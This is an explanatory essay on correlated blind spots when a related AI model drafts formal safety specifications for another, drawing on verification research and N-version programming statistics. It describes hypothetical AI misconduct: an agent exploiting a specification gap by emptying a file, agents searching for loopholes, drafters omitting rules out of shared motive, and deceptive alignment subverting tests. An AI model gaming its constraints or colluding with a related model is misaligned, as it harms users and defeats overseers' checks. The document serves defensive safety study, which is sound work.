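# Correlated blind spots when related AI models write constraints for one another

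## When one AI model writes the rules for another

A correlated blind spot is a kind of situation that two AI models both misjudge or fail to consider because their developers made them in similar ways. Such blind spots matter most when one model is meant to restrain another. Engineers who want to keep an AI system within bounds can write a formal specification, a statement of what the system may and may not do that is precise enough for a computer program to check. Each clause is a constraint. Writing specifications is slow expert work, and AI models now do a growing part of it. One model (the drafter) may therefore write the rules for another (the constrained system), and the two may be close relatives, such as successive versions from one company or copies of one model with different instructions.

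If the model writing the rules overlooks the cases in which the constrained model goes wrong, the specification will not cover them. How likely this is depends on how independent the two models are. Two models are independent when their failures coincide no more often than their separate failure rates predict.

AI drafting is already routine in some areas of computer science. In *Formalizing Data Structures and Algorithms with Agents* (2026), a researcher describes how AI agents produced more than 100,000 lines of specifications, code and proofs for parts of a standard algorithms textbook in a few weeks. The researcher provided most of the human oversight.

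### World model, specification, verifier

The fullest plan for governing AI by specification is *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They argue that testing can find bad behaviour but cannot show that none remains. For systems as dangerous as aircraft or nuclear plants, they want a quantitative guarantee instead, built from three components.

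The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification is a mathematical description, in the world model's terms, of which effects are acceptable. The verifier is a program that establishes whether the system meets the specification. The strongest result is a formal proof that the system will meet the specification for all inputs. A weaker result is an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

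Without a world model, a verifier can only compare a system's inputs with its outputs. It could confirm that a drug-design system produces well-formed molecules, but to limit how poisonous they are, it needs a model of how molecules affect the body. With a world model, a specification and a verifier, the AI system can remain a black box, because the verifier checks its outputs before they reach the world. The guarantee is always relative to the world model and specification that somebody wrote.

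Dalrymple and colleagues rank approaches to specification on a scale from level 0 (no specification at all) to level 7 (a specification that encodes everything humans might want, in every context). At level 3, people write specifications by hand for a few properties that are easy to express formally. At level 6, they do the same for comprehensive properties, with great effort. At level 5, an AI system synthesises the parts of the specification and humans audit all of them. Dalrymple and colleagues also expect AI systems to suggest new specifications, criticise proposed ones and produce examples on which two candidates disagree.

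The scale places a specification at level 5 whether or not the model that drafted it is related to the model it constrains, so the human audit has to compensate for any blind spots the two share. A person reading a clause can see that it is wrong or muddled, but a missing clause is harder to notice because there is no text to check.

### What a proof checker cannot check

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argued that humanity could use untrusted AI to develop its own restraints, because mathematical proofs are hard to find but easy to check. A formal proof is a string of symbols in which every line must follow from earlier lines by a fixed set of rules. A checker reads it line by line and rejects it at the first step that no rule allows. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a checker for a system called MetaMath that is only 300 lines of Python. Once people are satisfied that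 those 300 lines are correct, it doesn't matter who or what produced the proof, because even a brilliant and hostile AI cannot get a false theorem past the checker. People could therefore let such an AI discover the algorithm, write the code and find the proof without having to trust it.

The usual reply is that this moves the trust to the specification. The checker can confirm that a proof meets the specification, but it can't confirm that the specification matches what people intended, because intentions exist in people's heads and in loose English. Writing the intention down formally would just produce a second specification with the same problem. A program can do partial checks, such as looking for contradictions between clauses or testing whether the specification forbids each disaster on a list, but the list will include only disasters that somebody has thought of.

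Tegmark and Omohundro accept much of this. They divide producing proven code into four steps and want to keep one, writing the specification, "in the hands of humans". But they also say artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human abilities) should help ensure that the specification leaves out no desirable property. The AI assistant would then be looking for omissions, where a blind spot shared with the constrained system would do the most damage.

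Mathematicians faced the same asymmetry in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof, which he found with Anthropic's model Claude, ran to 17 million lines of the proof language Lean. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), several independent checkers passed it within about a day, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that "both the statement and the proof" were correct. The statement had to be certified separately because the checkers would have passed the proof even if the statement differed slightly from Riemann's conjecture. Mathematicians could compare the statement with a well-known conjecture, which is not possible for someone drafting a new safety specification.

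Smaller projects show the same division of labour. Anthropic and several partners built FlashProve, a prototype that proves which language model generated a given reply, and verified its protocol in Lean. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the system exists as a paper, a Lean protocol and running code, and that the team does not promise that the three agree. Someone has to check the Lean statements by hand. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes how a mistake in the company's trusted definitions, which a checker takes as given, weakened a theorem. Claude did not exploit the gap, and internally proved the stronger version that the company's paper had claimed. This reflects well on Claude in that instance, though it is one company's account of one project, and the checker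 would not have caught the mistake. The team found most of its problems only after building a tool to help people read the definitions.

If a correct specification already exists, a machine can compare a new one with it. In *Agentic Proving for Program Verification*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) found that Claude wrote "arguably valid" specifications for 98.8% of the problems in a benchmark, and that 81.3% also passed an automatic comparison with reference specifications, counting only the part of the benchmark that was correct. Outside a benchmark there is no reference to compare with, since nobody would need a model to draft a specification if a correct one already existed.

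Some specifications are short and nearly obvious. Tegmark and Omohundro think it is quite easy to state formally that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials (although a thief with a stolen password would satisfy that statement). Much of the recent success of AI in verification concerns simple properties like this one. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents proofs by Claude of security properties in 123 open-source libraries. According to РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a news report in Russian, Claude started from the libraries' existing fuzz tests, which bombard a program with generated inputs in search of crashes, and turned those into specifications. It therefore did not have to work out from nothing what counts as harm. Claude then wrote the proofs, and a separate tool, Rocq, checked them. Each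 guarantee covers only the properties, inputs and assumptions named in its proof.

Almost everyone agrees that a crash is bad, but problems grow as the system does more varied things among people. Designers cannot anticipate everything that will go wrong there, as Metz says of ordinary software in *Cyber Defence*.

### An agent empties a file

Suppose a company runs a coding agent, an AI system that carries out programming jobs on a computer by itself. The company asks another model to draft a safety specification for the agent, and that model writes, "the agent must never delete files outside the project folder."

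When the disk fills up, the agent picks a large file outside folder P and overwrites it with an empty file of the same name. The original file was someone's only copy of ten years of photographs. The verifier finds no delete action on any file outside P, so it passes all the agent's actions. No component has malfunctioned, the proof is valid, and the agent has kept to the specification. The photographs are lost because neither the drafter nor the agent counts overwriting a file with an empty one as deletion, and the verifier has no separate definition of deletion.

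A better drafter might have written the constraint about results instead of actions: for every file *f* outside P, the contents of *f* after the job must equal its contents before. That would stop the agent from overwriting, scrambling or shortening the file, or damaging its contents in ways nobody had thought of. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss "conservative" constraints of this sort, which are sufficient for safety but not necessary for it. The drawback is that the agent can no longer add a line to a log or update a shared library. Someone will then want exceptions, and each exception is another chance to overlook something. The constraint also requires a more detailed world model, because nobody can state the rule if the model records only which file names exist and not what the files contain.

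The harm in this story required two failures. The verifier would have stopped the agent if the drafter had thought of overwriting, and the gap in the specification would have done no harm if the agent had treated emptying a file as destroying it. Suppose that each model misjudges one situation in a hundred. If their errors are independent, both misjudge the same situation about once in ten thousand. Dalrymple and colleagues apply this arithmetic to backup components, such as the different sensors of a self-driving car: two parts that each fail at most once in *n* cases fail together at most once in *n*², if their failures are independent. If the drafter and the agent instead misjudge exactly the same situations, both fail once in a hundred, and the specification prevents none of the agent's mistakes. Real pairs of models can fall anywhere between these cases, or even fail together less often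 than independent models would, and a covariance term measures where a pair falls.

The constrained system may find gaps in the specification by searching for them as well as by chance. Dalrymple and colleagues invoke Goodhart's law, the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. "No delete actions" is a decent stand-in for "no lost files" until an agent has a reason to get around it. If an agent needs disk space and the verifier blocks every deletion, the agent will try other actions, and the ones that get through will be those the specification allows. A rare oversight in the draft can therefore come up often in use.

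### How two models come to be alike

A language model is a neural network, a large set of simple, connected arithmetic units. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Its architecture specifies how many layers the network has and how information passes between them. Most of today's language models use variants of one architecture, the transformer, and the same patterns may be easy or hard to learn for networks that share an architecture.

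In pretraining, the first long stage of training, the developer adjusts the network's weights until the network predicts the next piece of text well across an enormous collection of writing. Rival companies draw much of that writing from the same public web. If programming tutorials discuss deletion almost entirely in terms of the delete command, two models from different companies can both learn to equate deletion with that command.

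The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) uses "post-training" for the techniques that developers apply after initial training, such as refining a model for specific tasks. Developers commonly reward the answers that human or AI graders prefer. If two models learn from the same graders, or from graders who use the same handbook, they learn to meet the same standards, and the grading teaches neither model about problems the graders never notice.

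Fine-tuning, one of the main forms of post-training, means training an existing model further on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. A company might fine-tune one copy of a base model into a coding agent and another into a writer of specifications. Both would start from identical weights and keep much of what the base model learned, along with many of its blind spots.

In distillation, a developer trains one model (the student) to imitate the outputs of another (the teacher). The student picks up the teacher's errors along with its skills. Models that look unrelated, because they come from different companies and have different architectures, can still be related through distillation, since they may have had the same teacher.

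Relatedness is therefore a matter of degree. Models from one developer that descend from the same base or training recipe form a model family, and these should be the most alike. But the fact that a drafter comes from a different developer is weak evidence that its blind spots are different. These are all reasons to expect some overlap, but its extent has to be measured, as does whether it includes the cases that matter for a specification.

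### Shared mistakes and shared motives

So far, the drafter has left overwriting out because the case never occurred to it, and the agent has emptied the file for much the same reason, which makes this a shared mistake. The same omission could also come from a shared motive. The drafter may represent that emptying a file destroys it and still leave the case out to help the agent, because training has given it aims that the agent shares or a bias toward models like itself. Nobody can tell which happened by reading the specification, since the wording is identical in both cases.

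Questioning the drafter may help show whether a gap in its rules comes from an oversight, a misconception or a motive. Someone could ask whether replacing a file with an empty one counts as deleting it. A drafter that forgot the case will probably say yes and add a clause. One with a misconception will say no, revealing the misconception. A drafter with a motive for leaving the gap may give whatever answer ends the conversation. Tests can also miss motives. Researchers can count shared mistakes by giving many models the same problems and seeing which ones they get wrong together, but a count of motives assumes that the models behave under test as they do elsewhere. Dalrymple and colleagues say that empirical testing struggles to rule out deceptive alignment, in which a system detects that it is being evaluated and acts to subvert the result.

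The remedies for shared mistakes and shared motives can also conflict. A company that wants to avoid shared mistakes needs a capable drafter whose training differed as much as possible from the agent's. If it is worried about shared motives, it may prefer a trusted model, one too weak to deceive its overseers effectively, even though a weak model will overlook more. The most readily available trusted model is often an older and smaller member of the agent's own family. Such a drafter is unlikely to be plotting anything, but it may well share the agent's misunderstandings, for example about what "delete" means, because both learned from the same tutorials.

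## The probability theory of shared mistakes

A model from the same family as the agent can share some of the agent's misunderstandings and still write a useful specification for it. The specification's usefulness depends on how often its omissions fall in situations where the agent does harm. In the 1980s, software reliability researchers worked out how to calculate this kind of overlap for programs written by people.

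Makers of flight-control systems and other critical software sometimes use N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system takes a majority vote of the versions' outputs. Its appeal comes from hardware, where engineers multiply the failure rates of backup parts to estimate the chance that they all fail. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that this multiplication is almost never justified for software, even if the teams never speak to one another.

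### From programs to drafts

For each input, Eckhardt and Lee consider all the programs that programmers might write to the specification and take the share that would fail. Later authors call this share the input's difficulty. Analyzing constraint drafting requires two such quantities, because the drafter and the constrained system do different jobs. Let *c*(*x*) be the chance that the constrained system does harm in situation *x*, and *d*(*x*) the chance that the draft permits that harm.

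Both *c* and *d* are proportions over imagined repetitions. If a company put its coding agent into the same situation a thousand times and the agent destroyed a file in 20 of them, *c* would be 0.02 for that situation. If the company asked the drafter for a thousand separate specifications and 50 of them allowed the destruction, *d* would be 0.05.

Within any one situation *x*, the theory treats the agent doing harm and the specification failing to stop it as independent, because knowing whether the agent does harm on a particular run doesn't help predict which of the thousand drafts the company adopted. The chance that harm occurs and gets past the specification is therefore *c*(*x*) × *d*(*x*). The overall rate is E[*cd*], the average of this product across all situations, weighted by how often each comes up in use.

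Someone who assumed that the two models were independent overall would multiply the two averages instead. The results differ by the covariance of *c* and *d*:

E[*cd*] = E[*c*] × E[*d*] + Cov(*c*, *d*)

The covariance is the average of (*c* − E[*c*]) × (*d* − E[*d*]) across situations. Multiplying out the brackets and averaging gives E[*cd*] − E[*c*] × E[*d*], which is why the equation holds. Situations that are worse than average for both models, or better than average for both, raise the covariance. Situations that are worse than average for one model and better than average for the other lower it.

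*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) applies the same equation to AI models that write software and AI models that check it, with one function for the builder's flaws and another for the checker's misses. Drafting constraints is similar to checking code but harder, because a checker can examine the flawed code, while a drafter has to foresee the harm.

Ghanem applies the equation to one class of flaw at a time. For drafting, the description of a situation similarly has to include the kind of harm. If "the disk is full" counted as a single situation, a draft that forbids deletion but permits overwriting would look like a partial safeguard, even against an agent that only overwrites.

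### Why separate authors fail together

In Eckhardt and Lee's original case, both programs come from the same population of possible programs, so *c* and *d* are the same function. The covariance is then the variance of the difficulty, which cannot be negative. It is zero only if every input is equally difficult, apart from inputs that never come up. Eckhardt and Lee thought such uniform difficulty unlikely in most applications.

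Two coins illustrate the effect. Under one condition each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6. The two conditions are equally likely, so each coin lands tails half the time overall. If the coins were independent, both would land tails with probability 0.25. The actual probability is the average of 0.16 and 0.36, which is 0.26. The excess comes entirely from the shared condition, since neither coin influences the other.

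Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, explains the same result by treating one failure as evidence about the conditions. If one of two emergency pumps fails to start, an engineer has reason to think that conditions are harsh, and should expect the other pump to be more likely to fail than usual. Similarly, a landing in severe wind shear is harder to program for than level flight in good weather, so one program's failure is evidence that the input was difficult. When an agent has done harm, people should therefore be more suspicious of the drafted specification too. Among the harms the agent actually does, the draft permits a share equal to E[*d*] + Cov(*c*, *d*) / E[*c*], which exceeds its ordinary omission rate, E[*d*], whenever the covariance is positive.

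The excess is small for the coins but can be very large when failures are rare and concentrated on a few inputs. Eckhardt and Lee imagined a population of programs in which about 99% of inputs cause no failures and no input makes more than a tenth of the programs fail. The average failure rate is about 2 in 10,000. Two programs from this population would fail together on about six inputs in a million, roughly 145 times as often as if they failed independently. A majority vote would need 17 programs to bring its failure rate below one in a billion, whereas five would be enough if failures were independent. These figures were illustrative, but Knight and Leveson soon found strongly correlated failures in programs written by people, and Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, found them in programs written by AI agents.

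A drafter and an agent have different difficulty functions, so their covariance could have either sign. According to Ghanem, it cannot be negative if a common difficulty drives both functions, so that whatever makes a situation harder for one model never makes it easier for the other. When two situations are picked at random, the harder one is then at least as hard for both models, so the difference in *c* times the difference in *d* is never negative. The average of that product is twice the covariance.

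Two models can meet this condition without shared training, because most constraint writers probably do worse on situations that are unusual, poorly documented or hard to put into formal language. Ghanem argues that a shared origin strengthens the effect, because a model that tends to produce a certain flaw also tends to rate it as correct and so not flag it. This mechanism is plausible, but Ghanem reports no new experiment and lists the claim among hypotheses for others to test.

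### A capable relative and a careless stranger

To see how much the covariance can matter, suppose that 90% of situations are easy, 10% are hard, and the drafter is a close relative of the agent.

| | Easy situations (90%) | Hard situations (10%) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the agent does harm, *c* | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.068 |
| Chance that the draft permits it, *d* | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.105 |
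| Chance that harm gets through, *c* × *d* | 0.001 | 0.3 | 0.0309 |

If the mistakes were independent, harm would get through at a rate of 0.068 × 0.105, or about 0.0071. The true rate is 0.0309, about 4.3 times as high. A company that knew only the drafter's average omission rate of 10.5% would expect the specification to block nearly nine harms in ten. The specification would block only slightly more than half, and 97% of the harm that got through would come from the hard situations.

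Now suppose the company uses a different drafter, whose omission rate *d* is the same in easy and hard situations. The covariance is then zero, and harm gets through at the rate 0.068 × *d*, which is lower than 0.0309 whenever *d* is below about 45%. A drafter that overlooks 40% of what it should forbid would therefore protect the company better than the related drafter, which overlooks 10.5%.

An unrelated drafter will also find hard situations hard, so its omissions are unlikely to be perfectly even. If it permits 30% of harms in easy situations and 50% in hard ones, harm gets through at a rate of 0.0304, and the company has gained almost nothing by switching. The drafter's performance in the hard tenth matters most in this example. A different origin is useful if it improves that performance, which a general test of drafting skill would barely measure because most of its situations would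 be easy.

### Better than independent

Two programs can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the theory to programs that teams develop by deliberately different methods, such as different programming languages or kinds of testing. Each method has its own difficulty function. If the inputs that are hard under one method tend to be easy under the other, the covariance between the two functions is negative, and the programs show "better than independent failure behavior".

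In the example above, a drafter could have the same average omission rate of 10.5% but permit only 5% of harms in the hard situations and about 11% in the easy ones. Harm would then get through at a rate of 0.0045, about two-thirds of the rate under independence and a seventh of the rate with the related model.

There is some evidence that this can happen in experiments as well as in theory. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, report that Littlewood and Miller found a negative correlation in data from one experiment, but they call that case rather contrived and doubt that anyone could justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, mention experimental work in which different procedures for finding software faults did better than independence. Finding faults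 is more like drafting constraints than voting among programs is, because a drafter also has to search for ways things can go wrong.

Littlewood and Strigini distinguish several ways to pursue diversity, which would affect a drafter quite differently. The simplest is to keep the two models apart by stopping the drafter from seeing the agent's work, but they will still share whatever they learned from the same training text. A company can also force a difference, by choosing a drafter with another history or by having it start from records of past accidents instead of a list of possible actions. The best option, if the company already knows where the agent is weak, is to choose or instruct the drafter to be strong there. But the company may not know this, since the worst blind spots are the ones that nobody has noticed.

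Using two different methods can also be less safe than using one good method twice. Littlewood and colleagues describe a manager who already has the best available method and pairs it with a very different but much poorer one. The poorer method mostly fails on other inputs, but it still fails so often on the inputs that are hard for the good method that two programs developed with the good method would have been safer. They also describe the reverse, in which two inferior but complementary methods do better together than the best method paired with itself or with the second best. Both outcomes are possible in theory, and only measurement can show which one applies to a particular drafter and agent.

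*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each version of a program more reliable but may make the versions less diverse. Developers of AI models could face the same trade-off when they correct their models against the same public evaluations. Each model would lose the faults that the evaluations detect, so the faults the models still share would increasingly be ones that the evaluations miss.

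### Measuring the overlap

Ghanem proposes to measure dependence with a coincident-failure ratio, which is the observed rate at which flaws escape divided by the rate expected if failures were independent. For drafting, this is E[*cd*] / (E[*c*] × E[*d*]). A ratio of 1 means the pair's failures are independent, a higher ratio means they cluster, and a ratio below 1 is the favourable case Littlewood and Miller described. The ratio also equals the drafter's omission rate on harms the agent actually does, divided by its omission rate on harms in general. For the related drafter in the example, these rates are 45% and 10.5%, which again gives a ratio of about 4.3.

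Ghanem would estimate the ratio with a probe set, a collection of situations with known flaws. To apply this to drafting, the company might first run the agent in a sealed test environment and record the harms it does. It would then collect other harms of the same kinds from sources unconnected with the agent, and add harmless actions as controls so that a draft could not score well by forbidding everything. The drafter would write specifications without seeing any of this. Finally, the verifier would check the recorded actions against each draft, and the company would compare how many of the agent's own harms the draft permits with how many of the other harms it permits.

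*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple way to compute the expected overlap for a pair of programs. If two programs take the same *T* tests and fail *F*₁ and *F*₂ of them, independence predicts *F*₁ × *F*₂ / *T* joint failures. With 1,000 situations divided as in the example, the agent would do harm in about 68 and the draft would have gaps in about 105. Independence would predict both harm and a gap in about 7 situations, but the company would find about 31.

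A high ratio does not prove that the two models' shared origin caused it. The agent's own harms will tend to come from situations that are hard for everyone, while harms from other sources may come from easier ones. Nogueira and colleagues reduce this problem by analysing ordinary tests and edge cases separately. In the worked example, the ratio is exactly 1 among the easy situations and exactly 1 among the hard ones, so the whole excess comes from the difference between the two groups. The company would still have to find out whether the hard situations are hard for most models or only for this family, which it could do by giving the same probe set to an unrelated drafter.

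A safer drafter can have a higher ratio. Suppose the related drafter improves until it makes no omissions in easy situations. The rate at which harm gets through falls slightly, from 0.0309 to 0.03, but the average omission rate falls much more, from 10.5% to 6%. The ratio therefore rises from 4.3 to about 7.4, even though the drafter now omits less and lets less harm through. The ratio can diagnose dependence, but a company choosing between drafters should compare the rates at which harm gets through.

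Ghanem recommends a separate ratio for each class of flaw, because two models' mistakes may be independent for memory errors but strongly dependent for access permissions. Developers should remeasure the ratios whenever either model changes, and keep the probe set secret so that nobody can tune a model to it. The ratios are hard to estimate for rare harms, because a company will struggle to collect enough real failures if the agent does serious harm only once in a million runs.

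### Six ways to share a source

A company that cannot measure the ratio well can at least ask what the two models have in common. Ghanem lists six dimensions along which two roles in software development can share a source. The right-hand column below applies them to a drafter and the agent it constrains.

| Dimension | What the models may share | Possible effect on a draft |
|---|---|---|
| Data provenance | Pretraining or fine-tuning text | Both models accept what that text treats as normal, such as equating deletion with the delete command |
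| Model lineage | Starting weights, a teacher model or an architecture | The drafter makes nearly the same errors as the agent |
| Training procedure and vendor | Safety-training data and evaluation suites | Both models have the same habits about what counts as harm |
| Toolchain and context | System prompts, reference documents and supporting software | One mistaken document misleads both models |
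| Verification method | Reliance on learned judgement instead of fixed rules or proofs | The drafter's choice of what to forbid depends on the same kind of judgement as the agent's actions |
| Basis of the check | An idea of what the rules are meant to achieve | The draft contains the agent's own assumptions, and later checks accept them |

Using a drafter from another vendor changes the third dimension and part of the second. It usually doesn't change the first, because vendors train on overlapping public text. Ghanem therefore expects measured overlap in data, lineage and training to predict the ratio better than vendor names do, though this too is a hypothesis. A company can change the toolchain more easily, because it writes the prompts and chooses the reference documents itself.

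The last two dimensions help less with drafting than with other checks. A company looking for memory errors in AI-written code can use a conventional analysis tool that shares no training data with any language model. A proof checker is similarly independent of the agent, but it takes the specification as given. Ghanem leaves it to the people who own the requirements to decide whether the specification is right.

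### When the agent keeps trying

All the rates so far are averages over many drafts, but a company adopts only one. In the worked example, the hard situations might all be of one kind, such as overwriting, which 60% of drafts omit completely and the other 40% cover completely. Harm would then get through at a rate of about 0.001 for a company whose draft covers overwriting and about 0.051 for a company whose draft omits it, so no company would see the average rate of 0.0309. Littlewood and colleagues similarly argue that in software, average results can guide an early choice between methods, but engineers still have to evaluate the particular system they end up with.

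Averages are more misleading when the constrained system searches for gaps. The formula assumes that situations arise at fixed frequencies and that the agent's behaviour does not depend on the draft. An agent that tries something else whenever the verifier blocks it violates both assumptions. Littlewood and Strigini describe a similar change in computer security. Before anyone has found a hole, it makes sense to estimate the time until the first intrusion. Once someone finds it, intruders may exploit it intensively until someone repairs it, so its rarity in ordinary use no longer offers much protection.

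The comparison between the capable relative and the careless stranger also depends on how many times the agent can try. Suppose an agent intent on a harmful result has several ways to attempt it, and the draft permits each with chance *d*, independently of the others. With one attempt, the stranger, whose omissions are evenly spread, beat the relative at any omission rate below 45%. That threshold falls to about 35% with three attempts and about 17% with ten. With that many attempts, the agent will almost certainly get past the relative's draft in hard situations and the careless stranger's draft in all situations, so the relative's advantage in easy situations, where it permits only 5% of harms, matters more. As the number of attempts grows, the threshold approaches that 5%.

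This arithmetic probably exaggerates the danger for well-designed constraints. A rule that lists forbidden actions gives the agent another chance with every action the list might have missed. A rule that a file's contents must not change blocks all of those actions at once. Against a persistent agent, whether the drafter tends to write rules about results may therefore matter more than which model family it belongs to.

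Repeated attempts also change which harms people see. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, analyses systems that generate an answer, check it and try again until something passes. Any wrong answer such a system returns has passed the check, and the errors that survive repeated checks are those the checker is least able to detect. Han's results are mathematical, with tests on synthetic data, but the selection effect applies directly to an agent that retries its actions against a fixed specification. This is another reason to test a draft on harms the agent itself causes, and Han recommends the same approach for answer checkers.

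The drafter's omission rate can change even if the specification doesn't. *Variation in Verification* (2025) tested models that check other models' answers to reasoning problems, and found that the capability of the answering model determined how detectable its errors were. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) warns that stronger models' wrong outputs pass fixed checks more often, and advises developers to re-measure a checker's error rate whenever the model it checks changes. A specification is a fixed check, so if a company upgrades its agent and keeps the old rules, an omission rate measured against the old agent may be too low.

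### When neither model sees the gap

A shared blind spot may sometimes make deliberate exploitation less likely, because an agent has to recognise a gap to use it on purpose. If neither the drafter nor the agent recognises that overwriting can get around a ban on deletion, the agent will not choose it as a loophole. An unrelated agent that understands overwriting might spot the gap at once. A drafter that shares the agent's blind spots could therefore be safer against deliberate exploitation than one whose omissions the agent can easily see.

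The protection depends on what the agent doesn't know. If it doesn't know that an action is possible, it is unlikely to take the action for any reason. But if it knows about the action and doesn't see the harm, it will take the action whenever doing so seems useful. The agent that emptied the file of photographs didn't need to look for a loophole, because it saw emptying the file as an ordinary way to free up space. In such cases, failing to see the harm keeps the agent from exploiting a loophole deliberately but makes an accident more likely.

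The agent may not stay ignorant of a gap in the rules, either. The drafter writes the rules beforehand, while the agent later sees the actual files and learns which actions the verifier blocks. If its developers keep training it with rewards for finished jobs, they may reinforce an action that gets past the rules even though the agent has no concept of a loophole. Outsiders can also point out the gap. Ghanem cites evidence that inputs designed to fool one machine-learning model often fool others with a similar structure. Someone who wanted to misuse the agent could therefore study a publicly available model related to the drafter, learn what it tends to overlook, and give the agent instructions that exploit that weakness.

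## Independently written programs that fail together

The covariance formula shows how much protection a company loses when a drafter and an agent err in the same situations, but only experiments can show how often they do. The longest series of such experiments comes from N-version programming, where researchers count how often separately written programs fail on the same input. These experiments directly test whether programmers working separately make different mistakes. The results apply to drafting only by analogy, because the programmers start from a finished specification and a drafter has to produce one.

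### Twenty-seven students and a missile interceptor

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested statistically whether independently written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program that decides, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The program checks 15 mostly geometrical conditions, such as whether certain radar points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and combines the answers. The students could consult books but not one another. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, because a shared set could have removed the same mistakes from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program.

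Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as expected if failures were independent, and eight programs failed together on two inputs. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from California failed on all of them. Other pairs failed almost independently. For example, a program with 1,149 failures and another with 9,656 failed together on 15 inputs, compared with 11 expected by chance.

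About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found occurred in more than one program. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two methods give the same result in exact arithmetic, but sometimes give different results with the limited-precision comparison function the students had to use. Knight and Leveson attributed these mistakes to gaps in the students' understanding of geometry and numerical analysis, not to the specification. Attending the same classes does not explain the mistakes either, because the shared faults they examined involved programs from both universities. The student with the most experience of this kind of software made several of the same mistakes as the others.

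Algirdas Avizienis, who had developed N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles, objected that the students had worked too casually for the result to count against his method. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that nobody had shown that a stricter method produces independent failures. They also pointed to a NASA study of 20 programs from four universities that had reached the same conclusion. One of their critics was on the team for that study.

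The reply reports that many of the faults that made programs fail together seemed unrelated, and some were in quite different parts of the programs, but the same kind of input exposed them. Likewise, a drafter that doesn't share the agent's misconception could still leave a gap exactly where the agent does harm.

Bishop (1995) argues in *Review of Software Design Diversity* that the interceptor problem may be close to a worst case. If a result is true whenever any one of several checks is true, an error in one check affects the result only when all the other checks are false. The same inputs make them false in every program, so otherwise unrelated errors show up together. Safety specifications have a similar structure. The verifier blocks an action if any clause forbids it, so a missing clause does harm only when no other clause covers the action.

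### The same experiment with coding agents

Forty years later, Ron and colleagues gave the same specification, word for word, to AI coding agents. They combined 23 language models with five harnesses (the software that lets a model read files, run code and correct its work) and asked for one program each in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 12 produced no program, five crashed and four gave a wrong answer in the 200-test screening. The researchers then tested the other 48 on a million random inputs.

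Twenty-seven of these programs, more than half, never failed. Two or more failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. That ratio, 3.7, is lower than the students', but it is misleading as evidence that the agents are more independent, because an input on which two programs fail counts the same as one on which 18 fail.

According to the published totals, 21 of the 48 programs failed on at least one input. Those 21 programs form 210 pairs, and in 121 of the pairs both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. The only grouping that gives 121 is 16 programs with identical failures, which make 120 pairs, plus one other pair. The voting results imply that two more programs failed on the same inputs as the 16 and on others as well. So 18 of the 48 programs, in three languages and from several agents, all failed on the same 419 inputs.

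The table compares the two experiments. If three programs fail on the same input, that adds three joint failures to the pair-by-pair count, one for each pair.

| | Students (1986) | Coding agents (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per program | 702 | 387 |
| Inputs on which two or more programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number predicted by independence | about 126 | about 115 |
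| Joint failures, counted pair by pair | 4,550 | about 64,000 |
| Number predicted by independence | about 128 | about 116 |

Pairs of the students' programs failed together about 36 times as often as they would have if their failures were independent, and pairs of the agents' programs about 550 times as often. The pair count is more relevant here because a drafter and the agent it constrains are a pair. The comparison between students and agents is rough, because the two research teams generated their test inputs differently and a single mistake accounts for nearly all of the agents' joint failures.

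That mistake occurs in testing whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Three of the 15 conditions depend on this test, and the agents' programs failed mostly on two of those conditions. The correct method is to find the smallest circle that encloses the points, but many of the agents' programs computed the circumcircle, which passes through all three. The two circles are the same unless the triangle has an obtuse angle, and for a very flat triangle they differ greatly. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but their circumcircle has a radius of 13, so a program that uses the circumcircle will wrongly report that they do not fit inside a circle of radius 6.

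A program with this mistake was wrong on so few inputs that it had about a 92% chance of passing the screening. Ron and colleagues trace many of the shared failures to places where the specification is hard or ambiguous. The circle conditions are hard rather than ambiguous, since the circumcircle gives the wrong answer under any reading of them. Like a drafter's belief that deleting a file means using the delete command, the mistake gives the right result in ordinary cases and fails in unusual ones.

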